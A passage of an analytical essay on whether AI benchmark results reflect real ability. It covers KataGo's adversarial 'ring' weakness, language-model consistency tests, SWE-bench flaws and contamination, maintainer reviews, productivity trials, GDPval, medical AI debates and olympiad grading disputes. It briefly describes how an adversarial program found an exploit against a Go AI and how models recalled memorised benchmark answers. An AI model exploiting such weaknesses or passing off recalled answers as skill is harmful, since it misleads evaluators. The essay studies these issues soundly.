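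KataGo can lose most of its games against the adversary and still be superhuman, because "better" has to refer to results against a range of opponents. If the better player always won most of the games, the adversary would be better than KataGo, and the amateurs who beat the adversary would be better than both. Similarly, rock beats scissors, but nobody would say that rock is better in general.

Two common summaries of those results are average and worst-case performance. Average performance is the program's win rate across all its games, while worst-case performance is its win rate against the opponent it does worst against. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 knows the ring trick and beats the program 90% of the time, and the program always beats everyone else. Its average win rate is 99.91%, and its worst is 10%. The weakness would hardly affect a rating based on ordinary games.

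A superhuman player could also be defined by its worst case alone, as one that no human can reliably beat by any method. KataGo does not meet this definition. The right definition depends on the use. A club that wants a practice partner needs high average strength, while a site that offers a cash prize for beating its program needs to worry about the worst case, because people will look for tricks.

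Pelrine, the amateur, had no help during his games against KataGo, but a computer had found the weakness he exploited. KataGo's defenders can also object that his wins should not count for this reason, since the program had been public for about three years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. However, chess players routinely prepare with computers, and their wins still count. The verdict on KataGo does depend on the date, because the same copy went from unbeatable in practice to beatable once the human players it was compared with could learn the method.

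People have blind spots too, and a similar trick might exist against the best human players, but nobody has tested them in this way. The adversary that found the ring used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and the researchers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which nobody can do with a professional. However, a professional who lost a ring this way would watch for it in the next game, while a released copy of KataGo makes the same mistake again. Tseng and colleagues allow for human error by requiring only that opponents cannot lure the program into losing blunders that a human would not make, and none of the programs they tested met this standard.

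### Easy questions, asked again and again

Language models can also score high on average but much lower when every answer has to be right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

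The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. For the stricter score, a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100%, so they could answer the questions but did not always do so.

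*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure, which requires all 16 answers to be right. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978<sup>16</sup>). The actual 92.4% means that its mistakes were concentrated in certain families of questions, much as KataGo's were concentrated in certain positions. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as by miscounting objects. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text, just as extra search only partly protected KataGo.

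The news site GCN's report, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), points out that small error rates add up when a model has to complete many steps by itself. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a model with 97% accuracy per step has just under a 50% chance of completing all 23 steps of a task without a mistake.

The parallel with Go has limits. Nobody trained an opponent to defeat the language models. The exam measures their consistency on ordinary variations, so a determined attacker might find worse failures. For the original questions, Kelly's team kept only easy ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so models probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions in general.

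The exam also does not show that people are more reliable. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, even though the test kept only original questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. If the raters' mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their real score would probably be higher, because people also tend to concentrate their mistakes on particular questions. A fair comparison would require asking them all 16 times too.

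## From test score to working skill: coding and medical practice

Employers and licensing boards use exams to decide who can do a job. When an AI passes one of these exams, as GPT-4 passed the bar exam, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. People who pass this test can do the job.
2. The AI passes the test.
3. So the AI can do the job.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is only about people. It would have to be true of machines as well.

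A test covers only part of a job. The bar exam doesn't check whether a candidate can remember what a client said last week, notice that a document is missing, or realize that a case is too hard for them. It can leave these abilities out because people who have learned that much law have usually picked them up too. An AI may know the law without having these abilities. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who pass a surveying exam become good surveyors, mostly because they had to spend two years in the field before taking it. The 90% figure doesn't apply to a program that passes after training on surveying textbooks instead of working in the field.

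Researchers can gather evidence on whether an AI's test score reflects working skill. They can give the same test to many AI systems and check whether those with higher scores also do better work. They can separately test the abilities that exam takers are assumed to have. Most directly, they can have the AI do the job and ask the people who would use the results whether they would accept them. Programming is a good source of such evidence because much of the work is public and a computer can check part of it.

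### How SWE-bench Verified decides that a fix is correct

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a test made from real software repairs. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. Someone reported a fault on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a programmer fixed it. The AI gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write its own fix.

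To count as correct, the fix must then pass every hidden test. These tests are short programs that run the code and check what it does. Some fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone. Others pass both before and after the original repair, and check that the AI hasn't broken anything else.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 problems as a more reliable measure, and AI companies soon reported scores on it whenever they launched a model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to stop too.

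OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that the hidden tests often rejected good fixes. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a programmer who repaired the fault but chose another name would fail. In another, the tests check for three faults when the description covers only one.

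About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. An AI that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, only about 3 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

The second reason was contamination. The original fixes are public, so AI companies may have trained their models on them. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test's problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests that check the code required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled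 which version of the software had introduced that setting.

Faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it, so nobody can say whether 80.9% was too high or too low as a measure of skill.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A model that failed every broken problem could have scored at most about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. One likely reason is that some hidden tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes.

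### What the projects' maintainers would accept

A fix can pass every hidden test and still not be good enough for the project. Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project's code, also care whether others can read and extend the new code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 fixes by AI models. METR did not tell them who had written each fix.

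The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had previously accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its fixes.

On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to repair the fault.

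The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks that better instructions could solve many of the style problems. But the comparison favors the models in another way, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to supply new tests with a fix. The result does rule out the simplest reading of the benchmark, that a model scoring 60% can fix 60% of a project's faults without help.

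The newest model in METR's review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the results do not describe today's models. Current coding agents, models that can run programs and edit files by themselves, often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. METR has not repeated the review with them.

### Devin and the programming contests

Some companies claimed much earlier that their AI could do the whole job. In March 2024, the startup Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Devin had solved 13.86% of a sample of problems from the original SWE-bench, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system working without help. Cognition also released a video in which Devin appeared to complete a paid job from Upwork, a site for freelancers.

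The programmer Carl Brown went through the video and found that the client had asked for something different. Devin had also spent part of its time fixing errors in its own code. In January 2025, researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI described a month of trying Devin on 20 tasks. It succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. They could find no pattern to predict which tasks it could handle, which made it hard to save time by using it.

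Devin's score of one problem in seven was a real advance, but a human engineer would not keep a job with that record, so Cognition's own figure showed that calling Devin a software engineer was premature. Coding agents have since become everyday tools. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code was writing about 4% of all changes saved to GitHub, according to METR.

Contest results are much stronger evidence of skill, though of a narrower kind. At the September 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best student team solved 11, OpenAI's models solved all 12, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Ranked separately against the student teams, OpenAI would have come first and Google second. The problems were new, which rules out contamination, and both companies kept to the five hours. The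 claim that AI could match the world's best student programmers at contest problems holds up.

A student who does well in programming contests is likely to become a good engineer, because doing well takes years of practice and such students usually also learn to work on larger programs. The same inference is less reliable for an AI. A contest problem states everything the programmer needs to know, and nobody has to maintain the answer afterward. In ordinary engineering work, fault reports are often vague, and the repair has to fit into code written by many other people. Devin's testers and METR's maintainers saw AI fail at this kind of work, although the models in Devin's case were older than those at the ICPC.

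### Whether AI made programmers faster

AI models that can do much of a programmer's job should at least save programmers time. METR tested this in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterward, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

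The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a respectable test score did not guarantee that they would save the developers time. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for an AI to add, and the result might have been different for newcomers.

The slowdown finding is out of date, though people still quote it. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

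| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a time saving, but neither interval rules out zero. METR also concluded that the estimates were probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

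Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no time savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

In its February 2026 progress report, METR stated that recent models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure by how much. Many developers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is hard to define.

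Time savings can also overstate the value gained from AI. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, it asked both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken days by hand. The time saved looks enormous, but the gain in value may be small if the researcher would never have built the display by hand.

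### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI on office work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and software developers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, and completed the tasks themselves. Other members of the same occupation then compared the human's work with an AI's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

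This removes much of the need to assume that a test score reflects working skill, because the AI does part of the job and a professional judges the result. The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Counting ties as successes inflates these figures. A model that wins 30 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 30 is level with the professionals but scores 70%, and the professionals would score the same if ties counted as successes for them. Even so, a model that scores 83% loses only 17% of comparisons, so it wins more often than it loses unless at least 66% are ties.

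A more serious criticism is that each task comes with full instructions and all the files needed, and ends after one attempt. At work, people have to find out what a client wants, chase missing information and respond to complaints. OpenAI acknowledged this limit. In a win rate, a slightly clumsy report and a ruinous mistake also both count as one loss. And two judges agreed on only about 71% of comparisons.

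A month after GDPval appeared, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a test with very different results. Their Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural designs and video games. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

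The type of work explains more of the difference than the scoring does, since both tests compare AI with a professional's finished work and count a draw as a success. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects end in a 3D model or a video, and the agents often delivered damaged files or left parts out. The projects are also longer, and a client may refuse a whole project over one missing part.

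The 2.5% figure is for 2025 agents, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But the two results came out within weeks of each other, and an employer who had seen only one would have misjudged how well AI could do the other kind of work.

### An argument for AI without doctors

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. It argued that AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

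They argued first that language models already match or beat physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. In 159 consultations with actors playing patients, physician evaluators favorably rated 97% of the questioning about the patient's complaint by Google's AMIE system, compared with 50% for the physicians it was tested against. On difficult published cases, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first 60% of the time, while 20 physicians scored 15.9% on a subset of those cases. They also cited Microsoft's comparison of MAI-DxO with physicians who could not look anything up.

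The authors' controversial next step was to argue that adding a person makes the result worse when an AI is better than people at a task. They relied on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which people improved the result when they were better than the AI but worsened it when the AI was better. One reason is that experts tend to overrule a program even when they know it is more accurate. The authors expected physicians to fall further behind as they lose practice, and thought AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" areas of medicine by 2030.

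The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, rejected this. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials and that others contradicted the paper's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired report. Whyte also told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine, which he called "an art".

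The first objection is sound, and the paper's caveats already covered most of it by noting the shortage of real clinical evidence. The paper did cite a randomized trial in which patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI typically reached the right dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care, but that is one narrow task. The appeal to art is weaker, because it doesn't identify anything that would go wrong for patients if an AI took over.

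### When members of the public asked the chatbots

Whyte's example of contrary evidence was a trial that Bean and colleagues at Oxford published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

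Here, the inference from test score to job skill measurably failed. The models had the medical knowledge, but participants left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the models' answers. A physician who scored 95% on the written cases would normally also know what to ask.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler called it "a bad study" in a reply that Robert Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They pointed out that the participants, who were not ill, were passing on someone else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a person's life into a bad headache, a mistake they thought a real sufferer would not make. Wachter, a physician who accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already assembled the facts, had argued that patients usually don't know which facts matter.

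Both points have some merit. A person in severe pain would probably stress it, but might not think to mention that it began suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. The trial also used general-purpose models from 2024, which mostly answered what people asked. AMIE was built to interview patients, and newer models ask more questions. The trial shows that high scores on written cases did not carry over to ordinary people using those chatbots, but it does not show that AI cannot take a medical history.

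The two authors' best counterexample is a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and suggested treatment. Physicians with access to the suggestions then saw the patients, yet reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations to theirs. The complaint about simulations doesn't apply here, because the visits were real. The study is less convincing as evidence that physicians make an AI worse, because they may not have read its suggestions. It also compared only recommendations, not patient outcomes.

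That last gap appears in most of the evidence. In another study, two doctors assessed opinions on 76 emergency cases without knowing whether a model or a physician had written each one, and the model did at least as well at every stage. Adam Rodman of Harvard told Narang (2026) that this confirmed the models' diagnostic ability on real clinical data, but "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first or who can go home, and a correct diagnosis only partly settles those decisions. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji gave a similar warning, based on decades of attempts to improve hospitals.

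Rodman and a colleague, Andrew Parsons, have also argued that physicians should stay responsible for treatment decisions even where AI is better at diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) gives their reasons, which include the need to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome. Their argument is about who should be accountable, so more accurate AI diagnoses would not refute it. It also gives no reason to think a physician's involvement makes diagnosis more accurate.

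Public claims have gone further than the research. In late September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The same week, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). Kennedy's statement may well be true of medical knowledge, which is what written cases test best. Finding out whether patients would be better off following the advice would require trials that record their health.

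## Who does the grading: the mathematics olympiads and computer-checked proofs

A mathematical proof still has to be checked, but it is easier to judge than a doctor's advice because it is either right or wrong, and nobody has to wait to see how a patient does. Since 2024, AI companies have announced medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Much of the argument afterward has been about who marked the answers and what the markers could see.

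### Four kinds of grader

A company can grade its AI's answers itself, ask outside experts to do it, or submit them to the contest's organizers. It can also have the AI write its proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them.

| Grader | What the grader can verify | What the public must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company | How it ran the AI, including the computing power and the failed attempts | Everything, unless the company publishes the answers and its records |
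| Experts the company picks | Whether the answers they receive are correct | How the AI produced them, and whether the experts marked as strictly as the contest does |
| The contest's organizers | How many points the answers earn under the official marking scheme | How the AI produced them, unless officials watch it run |
| A proof checker | Whether every step follows logically | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and who found the proof |

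The company knows the most and has the strongest reason to grade generously. The other graders usually see only finished answers, so they can't tell how many wrong attempts came before a correct one. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. If a person reads all 100 answers and submits a correct one, it will earn full marks, even though the AI could not have told it from the wrong ones. If the AI picks out a correct answer by itself, that choice is part of its performance.

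A few weeks before the 2025 contest, Joseph Myers, a former olympiad medalist who had helped to score an AI entry in 2024, proposed how AI entries should be submitted and marked. His proposal appeared in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Myers wanted the AI to decide which attempt to submit, within a human-like limit on length, and wanted the people who had marked that year's students to mark it. In the same thread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard worried that companies whose models did badly would say nothing. Graders cannot correct for this because they never see the poor results.

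### How the olympiad marks its contestants

Contestants sit two exams on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a jury of national team leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem before the exams, and official markers called coordinators use it to grade. The coordinators and the student's team leader read each script separately and then meet to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the senior marker for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.

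Consistent grading takes a lot of work. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) is a blogger's account of being a coordinator in both years. The coordinators begin by trying to solve the problem themselves, and a first draft of one marking scheme took almost a whole day. The scheme for the third problem in 2025 was so harsh that vEnhance had to call over the senior marker several times to assure team leaders that it really was that strict.

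A mathematician hired by an AI company can tell whether a proof is complete, but can only guess how many points an official marker would take off for a gap, because the olympiad's marking schemes are confidential.

### A silver-medal score in 2024

In 2024, two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. DeepMind had Myers and the mathematician Timothy Gowers score the solutions, which earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

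The programs worked under different conditions from the students. Experts first translated the problems by hand into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) of DeepMind acknowledged in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. DeepMind had disclosed this from the start. The claim to a silver-medal score held up, but the result could not show that the programs would have won silver in the contest itself, where students have less time.

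A participant in Jiang's thread argued that the result amounted to a gold medal, since any student who solved four problems would surely pick up a single point on the other two. Myers replied that partial points are hard to get on the hardest problems, and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. Team leaders often ask for points for something that vaguely resembles the marking scheme, and coordinators are good at refusing, but a company that marks its own AI has nobody in that role.

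### Two gold-medal scores in 2025

On July 19, 2025, the day the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) closed in Australia, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42. The model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to Wei's statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Three former IMO medalists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on every score. OpenAI also posted the proofs online.

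Two days later, DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had also scored 35. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. According to Luong and Lockhart, IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the same criteria they used for the students. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, on which only six of the 630 contestants got full marks.

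The cutoff for gold that year was 35, so either company would have dropped to silver by losing a single point. The medalists who graded OpenAI's proofs therefore had no margin for error, whereas GPT-4's graders had 28 points to spare on the bar exam. The terse style of OpenAI's model made this a bigger problem. One participant in Jiang's thread could not follow the proofs and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was, though another found them quite clear. Myers did not think any of the 91 coordinators at the contest had marked the proofs.

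Publishing the proofs was the best answer OpenAI could give, because any mathematician could then grade them again. Nobody seems to have found an error that would lower the model's score, so it was probably right.

#### The argument over dates

DeepMind and OpenAI disagreed about when they were allowed to announce their results. In statements collected in Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said his company had waited at the request of the IMO's board. He said the board had asked that all AI labs hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it had done.

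Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI was outside the organizers' arrangements. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version of the contest, that OpenAI had declined, and that nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language.

Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general at the closing party and reported that the jury and coordinators generally thought it rude to announce so soon. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. DeepMind had the organizers' permission to announce, but it did not wait a week either.

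The complaint was mainly that early announcements took attention from the students, but they also made the results harder to check. Myers had warned in June that they would come while many of the people best able to comment were busy at the contest or traveling home.

#### What "officially graded" meant

In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader wrote that employees of an AI company approached graders with laptops at the celebration dinner after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The post does not name the company, but it was not the one that had just announced its result. The grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from using the channels that all the officials endorse. The grader wanted someone outside the AI companies to set and publish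 the conditions of such tests.

The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed DeepMind's score of 35 and said that graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. Neither his statement nor DeepMind's announcement says whether the solutions went through the full procedure of separate readings, meetings and appeals. Skipping any of it would probably not have changed the score, since the procedure matters most for flawed or incomplete proofs, and these five were complete.

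In a closing-day statement quoted in Jiang's thread, Dolinar also said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods and did not know how much computing power they had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The IMO could say only that a correct proof is valid, whoever produces it. DeepMind's announcement includes a similar note.

The companies disclosed some of this themselves. DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general tips for IMO problems. Students may bring only writing and drawing instruments into the exam, although they too have studied past solutions and memorized such tips. OpenAI said that its model was not built for the IMO, but Brown acknowledged that the company had trained it on carefully selected mathematical data, according to a post in *openai claiming gold medal results*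 (Jiang, 2025). Neither company said how much computing power it had used.

The medal was a coarse measure. vEnhance pointed out that the first five problems were unusually accessible that year and the sixth was very hard. Forty-five students tied on 35 points. A model that could barely solve the fifth problem would score the same as one that nearly solved the sixth but earned no partial credit. The gold cutoff also changes from year to year. In 2024 it was 29, so 35 points would have been a comfortable gold. vEnhance thought comparisons with human medals were more distracting than helpful and advised readers to look at the solutions instead.

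This is good advice for people who can follow the proofs. For everyone else, the marks established that both models had written correct proofs for five hard new problems, a large advance on 2024. The claim that the models had worked under the students' rules depended on the companies' word.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The July 2026 contest took place in Shanghai, where seven of the 666 students got full marks. RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42. Huawei announced the same score for its Celia system.

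According to a RedNote statement quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit answers within a time limit, and could not help their models. RedNote said the organizers then graded the answers, and it called the result the first perfect score by a language model under the IMO's official judging. In its quoted remarks, Huawei praises Celia's problem-solving but does not mention who marked its answers, so the evidence of official grading is better for RedNote than for Huawei.

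Waiting until the students were done protected the contest, but by then other people could discuss the problems and post solutions. The result therefore depends heavily on the deadline and the ban on help. Coordinators who mark a finished proof cannot tell whether a company obeyed the ban, and they couldn't in 2025 either.

Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote also promised to release dots-note-3.0 for anyone to download. If it releases the version used in the test, outsiders can check whether they can reproduce the score, which Dolinar could not do for the 2025 models.

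Others ran their own tests. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and wrote on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. The grading is weaker than for RedNote's result, because Das does not explain in his quoted comments who marked the proofs, and Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic.

Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested eight models on the same problems and had the proofs graded by markers who did not know which model had written each one. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* gives as its main result a run in which the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. Blind grading prevents favoritism toward a particular model, but a stricter marker could still have scored that run below gold.

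The perfect scores are much less sensitive to grading errors. They are 13 points above the cutoff, so even a grader who wrongly passed one whole problem would not have changed the medal. Who marked the answers mattered a great deal in 2025, when one point separated gold from silver. By 2026, the best models scored so far above the cutoff that Das's conclusion, that AI had moved "well past IMO math", is convincing even though his test was informal.

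### Rules set before the contest

The IMO's published regulations for 2026 do not mention AI entries. Two other olympiads have written rules on what companies may do and what they may claim.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, had to improvise. Its committee met in Bolivia within days of the 2025 IMO, and one member cited the backlash at the IMO as a warning. According to the minutes (IOI, 2025), one AI company was competing on site and two online, but nobody had signed an agreement. The committee then considered draft rules and raised no concerns about them.

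The wording each company could use depended on what staff had been able to see. A company competing on site, where staff could confirm that its system had no internet access, could say the IOI had verified that the system had no meaningful human help. A company competing online had to say that nobody had verified or supervised this. Every company had to wait a week after the closing ceremony before publishing, get the IOI's approval for its text, and not mention other AI companies in it. The IOI also asked companies to disclose any human involvement in as much detail as possible.

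The minutes also record a possible conflict of interest, because the AI companies were paying the IOI substantial sums under private sponsorship agreements. Nothing suggests that the payments affected a result, but organizers who depend on a company's money are less independent of it than they appear.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a contest in which school students solve problems about building AI systems. In 2026, it created a separate AI Models Track and published the rules before the August event in Kazakhstan. IOAI's *Rules & Format* page allowed later clarifications but ruled out substantial changes.

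Any organization could enter up to three models, only one of which could be unavailable to the public. The first entry was free and each additional one cost €25,000. On each of two days, the models had six hours to solve three problems, with up to 50 submissions per problem. Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, scored every submission in the same computing environment, so no company graded its own submissions.

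Under IOAI's rules, a person could start the run, watch the output and restart a service that failed, but could not correct or improve an answer. Companies had to declare the tools they used, including internet access, multiple agents and instructions written by people. IOAI also expected them to publish how long the run took, how much it cost and how much text was processed, which nobody had to disclose at the 2025 IMO.

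Only models that the public could use and whose results the jury could reproduce could win awards. An internal model would appear in the ranking only for reference. OpenAI's experimental 2025 model could have entered such a contest but not won a gold medal.

The rules also restricted what anyone could say about the results. The IOAI would publish the verified ranking and a report after a review lasting several weeks, and would release each model's percentile but not its private score. Only the IOAI could compare the models with the human contestants, and it promised to state any comparison "in bounded form". A company therefore could not issue a press release with its own calculation that its model had beaten 98% of the students.

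The process still depended partly on trust, because companies ran the models on their own computers and the jury judged their conduct from public information and whatever they disclosed in confidence. Each company could also nominate a representative to the jury, subject to approval. The medals could mislead readers who saw only a headline, because "gold" means something different in the student contest. The IOAI scored models relative to the best AI on each problem and ranked them only against one another, so the top model would win gold even if every model did badly.

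### The Erdős problems

In an olympiad, everyone knows that the problems have solutions and that the organizers have kept them secret. Research problems come with neither guarantee, so a grader also has to check whether someone has already solved the problem.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

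The mathematics was correct, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake. Weil had treated the website as the reference standard for what mathematicians had not yet solved, but it reflected only the solutions Bloom had found. Bloom could correct the claim within hours because he knew how he had made the list.

GPT-5's work was still useful because an old solution can be hard to find if its author used different terms or proved the result while working on something else. A claim that the model was good at searching the mathematical literature would have held up.

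### The Riemann hypothesis and what a proof checker settles

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every point where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026).

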